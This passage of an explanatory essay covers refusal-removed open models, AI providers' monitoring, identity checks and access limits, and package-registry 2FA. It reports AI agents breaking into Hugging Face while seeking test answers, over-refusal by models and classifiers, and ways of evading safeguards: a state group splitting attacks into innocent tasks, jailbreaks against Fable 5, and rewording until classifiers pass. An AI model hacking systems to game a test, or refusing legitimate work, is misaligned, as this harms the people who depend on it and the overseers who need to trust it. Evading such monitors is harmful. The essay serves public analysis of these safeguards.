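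404 Media found the copies with the help of Laura Wagner and Eva Cetinic, researchers at the University of Zurich, who had recorded at least 50,000 models that Civitai deleted. Only about a tenth of those had turned up on Hugging Face. Users presumably saved the models they wanted most, and others may have survived elsewhere, but the ban seems to have made most of the collection harder to get. Someone who didn't know about the index would not have found the copies on Hugging Face by searching for a name.

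These models had no refusals to remove, but their rescue shows how quickly a community can organise when a site gives notice of a ban. Civitai gave notice so that the original uploaders could save their work.

### What do people use them for?

People who use models with their refusals removed usually say that ordinary models refuse harmless requests, that security work requires attack code, or that they have a right to control software on their own machines. Some want sexual stories or role-play.

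Garcia and colleagues also found 1,643 applications on GitHub that use the models. About 37% were general chatbots, 16% were cybersecurity tools and another 16% processed documents. Sexual role-play and storytelling made up about 6%, although people can use a general chatbot for that too.

The complaint that models refuse harmless requests has good support. In 2023, Paul Röttger and colleagues tested models on 250 safe questions that sounded dangerous, such as how to kill (stop) a Python process. Llama 2, with its standard instructions, refused 38% of them outright. The document tools may reflect the same problem, since someone sorting thousands of court records doesn't want the job to stop whenever a file describes a crime.

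In July 2026, AI agents broke into Hugging Face's systems. According to the company's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), its staff tried to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events with leading hosted models, but the providers' safeguards blocked the requests because the logs contained real attack commands. The staff then used GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, on the company's own computers. Running it locally also kept stolen credentials from leaving the company.

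*When guardrails go wrong* presents the incident as a clear example of open models making cyber defence easier. The incident is much weaker evidence for removing refusals, because the GLM-5.2 that Hugging Face names is the ordinary version. Hugging Face also wrote that its experience was not an argument against safeguards on hosted models, and advised defenders to have a capable model ready on their own machines. The attack came from OpenAI's own models rather than from a model with its refusals removed. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* explains that these models were looking for the answers to a test.

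The figures on security work are harder to interpret. Garcia and colleagues classed 411 applications, or 25%, as explicitly malicious. That category covers hacking, fraud and malware but also, more broadly, content that specifically exploits the lack of safeguards. They classed all the others as "ambiguous", so the study has no figure for harmless applications. A tester hired by a company to break into its network needs many of the same tools as a criminal, and a project's description may not reveal which of them wrote it.

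The 25% figure is a share of applications and doesn't measure how much they are used. The 1,643 projects had about 11,600 stars (GitHub's bookmarks) in total, an average of roughly seven each, so most probably have few users. The count also excludes people who run a model privately.

Convenience seems to decide which of these models developers use. Hartford's models powered 30% of the applications, largely because a popular program for running models offers them by default. New applications rose from about 30 a month in mid-2024 to between 140 and 188 a month by late 2025. Growth sped up months before anyone automated refusal removal, while programs for running models at home were improving. The autonomy argument may explain why someone wants an unrestricted model, but application counts aren't evidence for or against that.

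Money motivates some producers. One AI company commissioned a refusal-removed model from Hartford and sells access to several such models. But Hartford complained in *Hugging Face goes from a ‘scrappy’ startup named after an emoji* (Forlini, 2026) that Hugging Face had never found a way for model makers to earn money from their work there. Most producers have published one free model each and are probably not motivated by income.

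### Critics and doubters

In July 2026, more than 6,500 models on Hugging Face had tags marking them as refusal-removed, according to *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (Stokel-Walker, 2026), an article for the AI news site Transformer. George Kurtz, chief executive of the security company CrowdStrike, told a conference that open-weight models were now almost as good as the best hosted ones and available to anyone "regardless of intent, with no guardrails".

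Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity expert at the University of Surrey, accepted that determined criminals could remove the safeguards themselves, but he distinguished this from offering the finished models to everybody. The rise in output after November 2025 supports that distinction. Automating the work would have made little difference if the need for a modest amount of skill and effort had not been holding people back.

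Removing refusals makes a model more willing to help without making it more skilful, so doing this becomes more dangerous as open-weight models improve. Stokel-Walker cites tests that Anthropic published in September of GLM-5.3, a successor to the model Hugging Face had used. It wrote working attacks on known browser flaws in 12% of attempts. In separate tests, a version with its safeguards removed complied with every harmful request. Anthropic competes with open-weight developers, so it has an interest in such findings.

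The developer who automated refusal removal told Stokel-Walker that it merely "turns a model into an answering machine". *Hugging Face遭揭露藏網絡攻擊AI模型 開源安全風險浮現* (何, 2026), a Taiwanese summary of the Transformer article, reports that he also said most of the demand comes from legitimate research. The GitHub figures don't show whether this is true. Woodward agreed that unrestricted models help professionals who investigate security flaws. Catherine Flick, a professor of ethics and games technology, thought the possible benefits did not outweigh the risks, especially because nobody can take back a model after its release.

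Some of the doubt comes from inside the field. Andrew Arditi, whose research helped lay the scientific groundwork for removing refusals, told Stokel-Walker, "I honestly feel a bit torn." He reportedly would like researchers to look for a compromise that lets users adapt a model without removing nearly all of its safeguards. That would address Hartford's complaint about novels and other cultures, but it would not satisfy someone who thinks a computer's owner should have the final say over everything it does.

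A different objection is that restrictions move the risk elsewhere. Gomes (2026) argues in *The Open-Weight Paradox* that if governments limit access to open weights without offering an alternative, people will turn to informal channels and foreign providers that are harder to supervise. Countries that can't afford to train their own models would also depend more on those that can. As evidence, Gomes cites smuggled AI chips and a survey in which 69% of organisations knew or suspected that staff were using banned AI tools. These examples show that some people get around restrictions, but not how many give up. Far more models disappeared from Civitai than reappeared on Hugging Face.

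### Hugging Face's rules and its sale

According to ConductAtlas' *Hugging Face Content Policy*, Hugging Face forbids content "designed to disrupt, damage, or gain unauthorized access to systems" and content that attempts to generate malicious code. A model with its refusals removed will write malicious code if a user asks for it, but it will also do ordinary tasks such as writing recipes, and its maker may not have designed it for either use.

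In early October 2026, Hugging Face took down a version of GLM-5.3 whose title advertised it for offensive hacking. Stokel-Walker found that the same uploader still offered another version of GLM-5.3 with its refusals removed to users who accepted certain conditions. The uploader claimed that this version refused only 7.5% of harmful requests. Other uploaders were still advertising models for cyberattacks. Hugging Face did not answer questions about why it had removed one model and left the others.

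If the company acts mainly on what a model's page advertises, an uploader can comply by changing the title. GitHub's *Synthetic media and AI tools* sets out a broader test that covers a project's configuration, its links and the help its maintainers give, as well as how they market it. This test takes more work per project and would still be hard to apply to a general model that comes with no instructions.

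Hugging Face has traditionally preferred gentler methods. Its *Ethics and Society Newsletter #3* describes a button for reporting content, a "Not For All Audiences" tag and support for use-restricted licences. These help people who want to avoid harmful material or follow licence terms, but do little to stop people who are looking for that material.

On 3 September 2026 Nvidia announced that it had agreed to buy Hugging Face for $12.93 billion. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, promised that the site would remain open across models, frameworks, clouds and computing platforms (Stanciuc, 2026, *Nvidia confirms it is buying Hugging Face for $12.93bn*). In October the US Justice Department was asking whether the purchase would give Nvidia control of a key distribution point for AI (Stan, 2026, *DOJ looks into Nvidia's $12.9B Hugging Face deal, Reuters reports*).

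Hartford told Forlini he worries that Hugging Face maintains software on which most new models depend, and that an owner who sells chips will be tempted to favour its own chips. Nvidia's promise addresses that concern directly, but it doesn't settle what will happen to models with their refusals removed. Nvidia needs the goodwill of Congress far more than a start-up does, so it may find these models harder to defend than a start-up would. But it also profits when people run open-weight models on its chips, whether or not the models refuse anything.

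### Torrents as insurance

Some users are preparing for Hugging Face to stop hosting these models. They also have reason to fear government restrictions. In June 2026 US export controls forced Anthropic to withdraw two hosted models for nearly three weeks, and by August the United States was considering a ban on open-weight AI, according to Udinmwen (2026), in *Chinese GLM-5.2 steals the spotlight after Hugging Face breach*.

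Pirate Face's *Turn AI into torrents that live forever* advertises copies of open models that "can never be taken down", which is an exaggeration because a torrent works only while somebody keeps sharing the file. A members-only site called LibreAGI tries to keep files available by giving members credit for sharing them, at four times the normal rate when only one copy of a model remains. If the site closed, others could use its public catalogue to reconnect the people who still had the files.

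Park (2026), in *LibreAGI*, a post on the Korean forum for the AI software PyTorch, examined that catalogue on 30 November. The catalogue listed 33 models, 23 of them with their refusals removed. All the original repositories could still be downloaded by anyone from Hugging Face. The site is therefore a backup in case Hugging Face removes them, and so far a small one, since Garcia and colleagues found thousands of models with their refusals removed on Hugging Face.

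LibreAGI also has its own rules. Staff review each model and accept only those under one of three named licences, and each file has to match a public original exactly. Park found four entries that appeared to have the wrong licence, but the staff do ask for one, which is more than most of the projects in the licence audits did. LibreAGI's members reject a developer's control over what a model will say, but they accept rules about who may join and what they may upload.

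### Taking hacking out of Kimi's training

The Chinese company Moonshot tried a different safeguard with Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open-weight model it announced in late October 2026. It removed material on cyberattacks from the training data to make the model worse at them, whereas refusal training leaves a model's skills intact. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the removal lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%.

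The model's failure rate on the test therefore doubled, from 9.5% to 19%. Its score of 81% was still 48 percentage points higher than the 33% scored by its predecessor, Kimi K3. Without the cut, the improvement would have been 57.5 points. Moonshot gave up about a sixth of the gain and released a model that was still far better at hacking than Kimi K3.

Filtering dangerous material out of a model's training data should be harder to undo than training the model to refuse, since removing refusals can't restore skills it never learned. In 2025 researchers from the open-source group EleutherAI and the UK AI Security Institute trained models on data filtered to remove material relevant to biological weapons. These models were much harder to teach that material afterward than models with other safeguards, and they showed no loss of unrelated skills. They could still use the information if somebody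 supplied it in a prompt.

EleutherAI applied its filter from the start of training. According to *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026), the new Kimi has the same base as K3 and differs mainly in its later training, so it probably kept whatever hacking knowledge K3 had. Filtering also hinders defenders, who need to understand attacks to stop them.

Little published evidence shows how open-model users reacted to the change. Maier, who writes a newsletter on AI, called Moonshot's account of it frank and unusual for a product launch. The weights were due by 4 November. Stokel-Walker found that by 11 November, the uploader of the GLM-5.3 model that Hugging Face had taken down was advertising an "unrestricted" version of Kimi K3.1. So at least one developer treated the remaining refusals as something to remove.

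Users have less reason to protest missing skills than refusals. A refusal interrupts their work and shows that the developer has judged their request, while a model that is slightly worse at writing attacks causes no interruption, and most users will never ask for one. A security tester who gets a poor answer from Kimi may be unable to tell whether the filter or an ordinary mistake is to blame, much as Ready feared with Claude Fable 5, but Moonshot announced what it had done before it released the weights.

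## Monitoring, identity checks and restricted access at AI companies

A company that keeps a model on its own servers can revise its safeguards after release, which Moonshot cannot do with Kimi, and can refuse to serve particular people. To do these things well, it needs to know what its customers ask for, and sometimes who they are.

### From request to answer

At Anthropic, a request to Claude Fable 5 can go through five stages:

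1. Classifiers check the request and everything else the model reads, including files and search results. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* warns that text the user never typed can therefore trigger a block.
2. Fable starts to answer, and the classifiers check the answer as well.
3. If they flag something, a weaker Opus model takes over in Claude's apps. Developers who connect their own software to Fable get a refusal unless they have set up a replacement.
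4. Anthropic stores the prompt and the answer, and automated systems look for patterns across requests and accounts.
5. Authorised staff can read flagged material. The company can then close the account or, in serious cases, tell the authorities.

The classifiers are designed to block many requests that are probably harmless. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) calls this a "safety margin" and says that Fable's was much larger than any earlier model's. Because of this margin, a jailbreak that gets slightly past the classifiers usually reaches only harmless material.

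False alarms are common even with a good classifier, because attackers are rare. Suppose one request in 10,000 comes from an attacker, and the classifier catches 99% of those but also flags 1% of the rest. In a million requests, it catches 99 of the 100 attacks and flags about 10,000 harmless requests. Only about 1% of the flagged requests are attacks, so a company that banned everyone it flagged would mostly ban innocent people.

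Attackers can also reword a blocked request until one version gets through. If each attempt independently has a 1% chance, the chance that at least one of 300 attempts succeeds is

1 − 0.99^300 ≈ 0.95.

If the company closes the account after 20 attempts, the chance of at least one success falls to 1 − 0.99^20 ≈ 0.18. The company must keep a record of earlier requests to do this. The attacker can still open 14 more accounts and make all 300 attempts, so bans work much better when new accounts are hard to get, which is the main safety argument for identity checks.

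Companies also have to decide when to tell the police. US law requires them to report apparent child sexual abuse material, but they mostly set their own thresholds for threats of violence. In June 2025 OpenAI closed an account over violent content but decided the case did not justify telling the police. In February 2026 the account holder carried out a mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. With a lower threshold, OpenAI might have alerted the police, but it would also have sent them conversations from people writing fiction or venting anger.

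Anthropic studies usage in bulk with a tool called Clio, which it described in December 2024. Claude summarises each conversation in a sample and leaves out personal details. The software then groups similar summaries, discards groups that are too small, and describes the rest. An analyst can learn, for example, that many people want help with job applications without reading their conversations.

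With Clio, Anthropic found a network of accounts producing search-engine spam, although the individual conversations had not looked suspicious. It also found harmless material that its other safeguards were flagging, such as combat statistics from Dungeons & Dragons. A small number of staff can trace a group of conversations back to accounts for safety investigations, so users' privacy depends on Anthropic's internal rules as well as on Clio's design.

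### How long companies keep prompts

Many business customers have zero data retention agreements, under which the provider discards prompts and answers after processing a request. Anthropic made an exception to those agreements for its most capable models. Anthropic's *Covered Models* applies the exception wherever customers use these models, including through Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's clouds.

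Google's *Abuse monitoring* sets a longer default retention period for developers who use Gemini. *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic's Data Retention Policies* says Anthropic can keep flagged content for up to two years.

| Service | Normal retention | Other terms |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable and Mythos models | At least 30 days | Eligible businesses can temporarily have zero retention on Fable |
| Other Claude models, for businesses | Whatever the customer's agreement says | Zero retention available to eligible customers |
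| OpenAI's models, for developers | OpenAI keeps abuse-monitoring logs for up to 30 days | Zero retention available to eligible customers, except for images flagged as possible child abuse |
| Gemini, for developers | 55 days | Authorised staff may review flagged material |

In *Anthropic requires 30 day data retention for Fable and Mythos*, a Hacker News thread started by lebovic, one commenter objected to Anthropic's promise to delete data after 30 days "in almost all cases" because they thought "almost" would let the company keep data for as long as it wanted. They also pointed out that a coding agent's traffic can amount to a developer's entire codebase.

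Courts can also obtain stored prompts. When Google moved to 55-day retention in 2024, Willison noticed that its terms allowed disclosure for legal reasons and wondered whether somebody could subpoena the logs. In 2025, a court hearing the *New York Times*' copyright case ordered OpenAI to preserve chats it would normally delete, including some that users had erased. The order did not affect customers with zero retention because OpenAI had never kept their data.

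Anthropic replies that some attacks cannot be detected from any single request. In November 2025 it reported that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used Claude Code against about 30 organisations and broken into a few of them. The group divided its attacks into small, innocent-looking tasks and told Claude that it worked for a security firm. Anthropic spotted the activity in mid-September, spent ten days investigating, closed the accounts, and informed the victims and the authorities. Outside researchers complained that the report had too little technical detail for them to check its claims. Monitoring detected a campaign that checks on individual requests had missed, but only after some organisations had been breached.

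Anthropic's more recent evidence is vaguer. *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* mentions "substantial evidence" of attempted misuse, from fraud to sophisticated cyberattacks, some of it through stolen customer logins, but gives no counts. The European Commission's AI Office also sees some value in monitoring. According to Uuk, it has said that companies can analyse how people use a model as part of their safety checks after release.

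### Showing a passport

In April 2025 OpenAI began asking developers to verify their organisation before they could use some of its newest models. A person from the organisation had to present a government identity document, and each document could verify only one organisation every 90 days. OpenAI said a small minority of developers were misusing its service. It had also accused the Chinese company DeepSeek of training on answers from OpenAI's models, so it had a commercial reason to find out who its customers were.

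Anthropic added identity checks in April 2026, and its *Identity verification on Claude* says they now apply to "a few use cases". An individual shows a physical passport, driving licence or identity card and may have to take a live selfie. A business also gives its registration number. An outside company, Persona, holds the images, and Anthropic can view them when necessary, for example to review an appeal. Anthropic says it does not use them for training.

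Biometric Update's *Update on identity, age verification for Claude prompts user pushback* reports that Claude users disliked the choice of Persona, whose investors include Founders Fund, the venture capital firm Peter Thiel co-founded. Discord's users had already raised the same complaint, and Persona replied that Thiel has no role in running the company. The article's evidence that the community was "overwhelmingly" hostile is an AI-written summary of one Reddit thread, so the extent of the opposition is unknown.

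Eric Hughes accepted proof of identity, but a passport check reveals much more than its purpose requires. To enforce a ban, Anthropic needs to know only that a new customer is not a banned one using another name, not her date of birth or what she looks like. In 1985 David Chaum proposed credentials that let a person prove one fact about herself to an organisation without giving her name. An issuer could check a customer's passport once and give her a token that lets her open one account at each AI company. She would still have to trust the issuer, but the AI company would hold no passport data that could be leaked.

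### Mythos for selected partners

In April 2026 Anthropic decided that Claude Mythos Preview was too good at hacking for general release, and offered it to selected organisations through a programme called Project Glasswing. These organisations included Microsoft, Amazon and Cisco, according to ITPro's *Anthropic just launched Claude Fable 5*. They would use the model to find and fix flaws in important software before attackers had a comparable tool. TechCrunch's *Cybersecurity researchers aren’t happy about the guardrails on Anthropic’s Fable* (2026) reports that Anthropic had extended access to hundreds of organisations in 15 countries by early June.

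OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber, which began in February 2026, lets individual security workers verify their identity to get fewer refusals. Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program does something similar for its Opus models, but not for Fable.

A bank can pass vetting more easily than someone who looks for bugs at home under a pseudonym, yet such independent researchers find many serious flaws. Vetting also conflicts with the open-source rule that forbids discrimination against persons or groups. Few free-software developers would accept its premise that access to some software should depend on who wants it.

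### Three weeks without Fable

Fable 5 had been public for three days when the US government restricted it. Researchers at Amazon had found prompts that got the model to identify software vulnerabilities despite its safeguards, and in one case to write code demonstrating an attack. On 12 June, Anthropic received an export-control order to cut off access for every foreign national, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that the letter did not explain the security concern in detail. A US official confirmed to Bloomberg that the Commerce Department had sent it.

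Anthropic switched off Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for everyone because it had no reliable way to check customers' nationality in real time. With complete identity records, it could have excluded only non-Americans. Willison (2026) responded, "Well this is nuts", in *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*.

Anthropic complied but argued that the same standard would stop almost every new model, since all known safeguards have some narrow jailbreak. It then tested other models on the task that had alarmed the government and reported that all of them could produce the same demonstration, including its own small Haiku model and Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K2.7. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result. If the result is right, the order denied Fable's customers a capability that attackers could already get elsewhere.

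The government let Anthropic restore Mythos to some US organisations on 26 June, and lifted the controls on 30 June. Fable returned the next day with a new classifier that blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases. Anthropic admitted that the classifier would also flag harmless requests more often during ordinary coding and debugging. By then the government had asked OpenAI to limit its GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners, according to Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*.

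In 2026, a single letter was enough to cut off access to a hosted model worldwide, whereas the encryption controls of the 1990s could not recall copies of PGP that were already abroad. This gives developers a practical reason to choose a downloaded model over a hosted one, whatever they think of Anthropic's own rules.

### Security researchers locked out

Security researchers were complaining about Fable's classifiers before the withdrawal. Matt Suiche, a veteran of the field, told TechCrunch that asking the model for secure code was enough to get a weaker model instead. He thought the safeguard was reacting to keywords. Anthropic describes it as a set of AI systems with a wide margin for error, which could easily look like keyword matching to users.

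Cisco Talos' *The safety penalty* is named for the disadvantage to defenders when safeguards meant for the general public block their work. It advises security teams to measure how often their models refuse. According to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*, Claude Opus and Fable were the hosted models that would not analyse Hugging Face's attack logs in July.

Rules meant to make Claude Fable 5 safer also made this powerful model harder for independent testers to evaluate. *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems* reports that Fable refused some test questions or passed them to Opus 4.8, so a score could mix two models. Some testers withheld their private questions because Anthropic would store them. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs a well-known reasoning test, declined to run its verified tests of Fable for that reason.

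Bruce Schneier, a cryptographer who helped write the 1997 report against key recovery, has raised the opposite concern. *Cybersecurity and the Gap Between Skill and Ability* (2026), on his blog Schneier on Security, points out that many doctors know how to poison someone undetectably, and that murderous doctors are rare because their long training also teaches a professional ethic. An AI model gives the ability to do harm to people who have had no such training. The classifier cannot distinguish Suiche, whose skill was never the danger, from a beginner who has copied his wording.

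Vetted access is the obvious remedy, and Anthropic says in its help pages that it plans to consider ways of opening Fable to more defensive security and biology work. Until defenders have that access, the burden on them is justified only while Fable is clearly better at attacks than models an attacker could download with their refusals already removed.

### Did the restrictions drive people to open models?

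Critics of the restrictions often predict that developers will leave for open-weight models. Use of those models rose sharply in 2026. Vercel runs a service that passes requests from applications to many models. Its *AI Gateway Production Index* (2026) reports that open-weight developers' share of the text handled, measured in tokens, rose from 11% in April to 29% in June. *OSS models decisively overtook Proprietary models in market share* (2026) reports that open-weight models' share on OpenRouter, a similar service, rose from 40% in March to 60% in mid-June.

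Much of that growth came before Fable's launch on 9 June, so Fable's restrictions cannot have caused that part of it. Price was probably a bigger factor, since the 29% of tokens on Vercel accounted for less than 4% of spending. Anthropic received 61% of all spending and at least 72% of spending on coding agents, where mistakes are expensive.

*Quantitative Analysis* (2026) concludes from data on the weeks around the withdrawal that Z.ai's GLM-5.2 took much of Anthropic's share on OpenRouter. Its figures also cover DeepSeek, Xiaomi, MiniMax and Tencent, four other Chinese developers that publish weights, so they allow a further check.

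| Week in June 2026 | Anthropic | Z.ai (GLM) | All five Chinese developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2–8 | 19.1% | 0% | 66.8% |
| 9–15, Fable launched and withdrawn | 20.7% | 0% | 67.6% |
| 16–22, GLM-5.2 released | 17.7% | 4.7% | 67.2% |
| 23–29 | 17.6% | 6.7% | 65.8% |

Anthropic lost 3.1 percentage points after the launch week, but the five Chinese developers together lost 1.8, so at least part of GLM's gain looks like customers moving from one open-weight developer to another. The zeros also look wrong, because the same analysis counts about 63 billion tokens a day for an older GLM model in early June, or nearly 2% of that week's total. GLM-5.2 came out four days after the withdrawal at about a fifth of Opus 4.8's price, and would have attracted users even without the withdrawal.

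Both services make it easy to change models, so their customers probably switch more readily than most. Neither service counts people who subscribe to Claude directly. A fairer test, which nobody has published, would compare developers whose work the classifiers often block, such as security testers, with developers in other fields before and after 9 June.

Individual cases, such as Hugging Face's switch to GLM-5.2 in July, are more persuasive. But customers don't always respond to a restriction by switching to an open model. Companies that rejected Fable's 30-day rule could keep zero retention on earlier Claude models, and ARC Prize didn't run the test. The restrictions seem to have led some specialists to switch to open models, but most of the growth in those models had other causes.

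### Safety rules and business rules

On 10 June, the day after Fable's launch, Armin Ronacher, who created the Python web framework Flask, published *Gaslighting Openness*, an essay about companies that present restricted access as a benefit to their users (Ronacher, 2026). He accepts that some of Anthropic's limits may be defensible, but objects that the company has every financial reason to restrict its models and that "they wrap those restrictions in safety and (national) security language". His main example is distillation, in which developers train one model on another's answers so that it acquires some of the same skill. He writes that Anthropic trained on public works and then stops open-source developers from learning from the result.

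Anthropic's help page encourages this reading by listing distillation and frontier AI development alongside hacking and biology as reasons for sending a request to a weaker model. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reported that distillation was among the categories blocked at launch. The reasons for these limits differ a good deal.

| Limit | Safety reason | Commercial reason |
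|---|---|---|
| Hacking and biology | Users could do serious harm | Little, since false alarms annoy paying customers |
| Distillation | A copy may have the skills without the safeguards | Protects the money spent on training |
| Frontier AI development | Could speed up less careful developers | Slows competitors |
| Using answers to build a competing model | The same as for distillation, if the competitor is careless | Slows competitors |
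| Using a cheap subscription in another company's program | Very little | Keeps customers in the provider's own program |

Bans on building competing models are common in the industry. Google's *Gemini API Additional Terms of Service* contains one, and Tan, Vincent and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, also cite OpenAI's. They call such terms commercially understandable but warn that the terms can limit independent testing.

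The last row of the table matters to many programmers who never ask about hacking. In January 2026 Anthropic blocked OpenCode, an open-source coding agent, and similar programs from using Claude subscriptions. As Tan and colleagues explain, people who prefer an open program have to pay by the token, which costs several times more. Anthropic's own program records how its users work. Developers who have lost a favourite tool because of a billing rule are unlikely to assume that the company has good reasons for its safety rules.

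How a customer can get a limit lifted helps show which of the two kinds it is. Security organisations get hacking restrictions relaxed by showing that they can be trusted. An OpenCode user regains access to Claude by paying more, so that limit doesn't depend on trust.

Distillation is harder to classify. An attacker would benefit from copying Fable's skill at finding software flaws, and the copy would lack Anthropic's classifiers. But a student who trains a small model to summarise Fable's recipes poses no such risk, and a ban that covered her would protect only Anthropic's revenue. Behnam Neyshabur, who formerly co-led Anthropic's work on an AI scientist, made a similar complaint about the limit on AI research. Goldman quotes him imagining Claude telling people who use AI against disease, "Working on AI for cancer? Sorry, I can't help you."

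When Fable returned in July, Anthropic again combined a safety change with a price change. The model had a stricter classifier, and subscribers could spend only half of their weekly allowance on it until 7 July, after which they had to buy credits. *Quantitative Analysis* reports that Hacker News users called this a bait and switch, and that anger at Anthropic's business practices soon exceeded anger at the government. The paper's measure of sentiment is rough, but the timing made it easy to predict that users would confuse the two changes. Anthropic could have announced them separately.

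The 30-day retention rule is better evidence that safety was a real motive. Anthropic lost customers over it, and acknowledged in an August risk report that the rule would be unpopular and could hurt its business if competitors did not copy it.

### Models that nobody else can watch

People who do not want an AI company to read their prompts can run an open-weight model on their own computers. SANS, which trains security professionals, recommends keeping one for investigations. The drawbacks are that the hardware costs money and the model is usually weaker.

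Sealed inference tries to combine a large hosted model with the privacy of a local one:

1. The provider runs the model in a protected part of a processor, whose memory the server's operator cannot read.
2. The processor signs a statement identifying the exact software running there.
3. The user's device compares this statement with published code. It then encrypts the prompt with a key that only the protected part can use.
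4. The model decrypts the prompt, writes an answer and encrypts it for the user. The published code shows that the software keeps no copy.

Apple has used this approach since 2024 for AI requests too large for a phone, and Moxie Marlinspike, who founded Signal, built a chatbot called Confer on it. Users still have to trust the maker of the processor, and researchers with physical access to servers have broken several such protections. A server could in principle compute on data that stays encrypted throughout, but this is still far too slow for large language models.

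An operator who cannot read prompts can still put a classifier inside the sealed part of the system to block individual requests. The classifier could also report how many of each customer's requests it blocked, so the operator could stop someone who had reworded a blocked request twenty times. But the operator would not find the group that hid its attacks in innocent-looking tasks, because the classifier would have blocked few of them. The operator also could not check whether a flagged customer was an attacker or a novelist.

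OpenAI and Anthropic have both proposed compromises for business customers. OpenAI announced Private Safety Processing on 19 August 2026 in *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models*. Automated systems will look for patterns in prompts that the customer stores, or that OpenAI stores encrypted with the customer's keys. OpenAI's staff will see only the type and severity of the activity, while the customer will see the full alert.

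Anthropic announced its version, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, on 1 September. Customers can keep the logs in their own cloud accounts, and they receive the alerts without review by Anthropic's staff. The company designed the system with more than 100 customers, including large US banks, so work must have started before OpenAI's announcement. Anthropic was still introducing the system in November.

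Alerting the customer works well when an outsider has stolen the customer's login, but less well when the customer is the attacker and can ignore the alert. Anthropic's classifiers still check every request, and Anthropic can withdraw the zero-retention option that eligible customers have for now. *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic's Data Retention Policies* points out that a promise about employees doesn't cover software, which has to decrypt the data to scan it. When the two companies made their announcements, neither had published an independent audit.

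Both schemes are for organisations. A journalist with a personal Claude subscription may have better reasons than a bank to keep her questions private, but to use Fable she has to let Anthropic store them for at least 30 days.

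## Controls that open-source developers chose for themselves

Developers who resent identity checks at AI companies accept strict rules in their own communities. Since 2024, publishing a Python package has required more than a password, and some well-known open-source projects reject all AI-generated code.

### Two-factor login at the package registries

A package registry is a site where programmers download other people's code to use in their own. Two of the largest are npm for JavaScript, which GitHub owns, and the Python Package Index (PyPI), which the non-profit Python Software Foundation runs. An attacker who steals a maintainer's password can publish a malicious version of a package that thousands of machines install within hours. Two-factor authentication (2FA) requires something besides the password, usually a six-digit code from an app or a touch on a small hardware key.

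Few developers had chosen to use two-factor authentication (2FA). In May 2022, only 16.5% of active GitHub users and 6.44% of npm users used it, according to GitHub's *Software security starts with the developer*. By then npm had begun to require it, starting with maintainers of the 100 packages with the most dependents (GitHub's *Top-100 npm package maintainers now require 2FA* (2022)).

PyPI followed in July 2022 with a two-factor authentication requirement for maintainers of "critical" projects, which it defined as the top 1% by downloads. More than 3,500 projects qualified, and none could opt out of the designation. Google donated 4,000 hardware keys, enough for PyPI to offer 2,000 eligible maintainers two each in case one got lost. PyPI could ship the keys to only 11 countries. Everyone else could buy a key or use an app.

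One maintainer deleted his package, atomicwrites, and registered it again as a new project. James Bennett's *Yes, I have opinions on your open source contributions* notes that the testing tool pytest depended on it. Installations that specified an older version stopped working, and Donald Stufft, a PyPI administrator, spent about an hour restoring 35 files. In a notice preserved in Ecosyste.ms' *python-atomicwrites*, the maintainer calls the episode "a stunt of mine" and declares the package unmaintained.

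Armin Ronacher, who later accused AI companies of passing off business limits as safety, also received PyPI's email. In *Congratulations*, Ronacher (2022) called 2FA sensible but objected that authors don't choose to have their packages designated critical, and that if PyPI could require 2FA, it might later require signed releases or guaranteed response times. He preferred a system in which companies that use free packages check each version themselves and share the results. His fear of further limits was reasonable, because Stufft (2022), in *Stop Allowing deleting things from PyPI?*, had responded to the atomicwrites incident by proposing that authors lose the power to delete established projects.

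In May 2023 PyPI extended the 2FA rule to everyone who maintains a project, with effect from the end of the year. PyPI (2023) argued that an attacker needs only one weak account among all the packages on a victim's machine. Suppose a program uses 200 packages, and each year an attacker has a 1 in 1,000 chance of taking over any one of them. The chance of at least one takeover is

1 − 0.999^200 ≈ 0.18.

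Making the 100 most popular packages perfectly safe lowers the risk only to about 0.10 (1 − 0.999^100), so more than half of it would remain under a rule for critical projects.

Some maintainers saw PyPI's two-factor authentication (2FA) rule as unpaid work for the benefit of companies. PyPI replied that individuals are more exposed than businesses, which can hire people to vet packages and often have insurance. In *What Security Tokens For 2FA Say About FOSS Consumers*, Depierre (2023) did not oppose the rule but noticed a double standard, since hardly any company he knew of gave hardware keys to its own engineers.

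### What the login figures measure

GitHub's *Securing millions of developers through 2FA* (2024) reports that nearly 95% of the contributors told to enable two-factor authentication (2FA) in 2023 did so. At most about one in 20 had refused, left or not come back. Requests for help with 2FA fell by a third, which GitHub credits to better design.

By August 2024, just over 140,000 of PyPI's roughly 850,000 accounts, or about 16%, had two-factor authentication (2FA). Many accounts are dormant, however, and among people who had logged in since January the share was about 80% (PyPI's *Safety & Security Engineer* (2024)). The other 20% could do nothing on the site until they enrolled. These figures show that people complied, but they are weak evidence of whether people approved.

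Phishing can defeat six-digit login codes. In July 2025 attackers sent PyPI users to a fake login page that passed each password and code straight to the real site. A hardware key would have prevented this, because the browser checks the site's address before the key responds. By the end of that year, more than 52% of active users had a phishing-resistant login method, according to PyPI (2025).

GitHub had more trouble when it tightened the rules for automated publishing. After a worm called Shai-Hulud spread through npm in 2025, partly by using stolen credentials, GitHub cancelled all of npm's older long-lived access tokens on 9 December. Command-line logins now expired after two hours. *npm to Implement Staged Publishing After Turbulent Shift Off Classic Tokens* (Gooding, 2026) describes maintainers who had to reconfigure dozens of packages by hand, and others who had to log in again every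 two hours to install private code. Within days npm extended the session to 12 hours. The complaints were mostly about lost time, so inconvenience explains them better than beliefs about who should control a package.

### How security researchers came to accept deadlines

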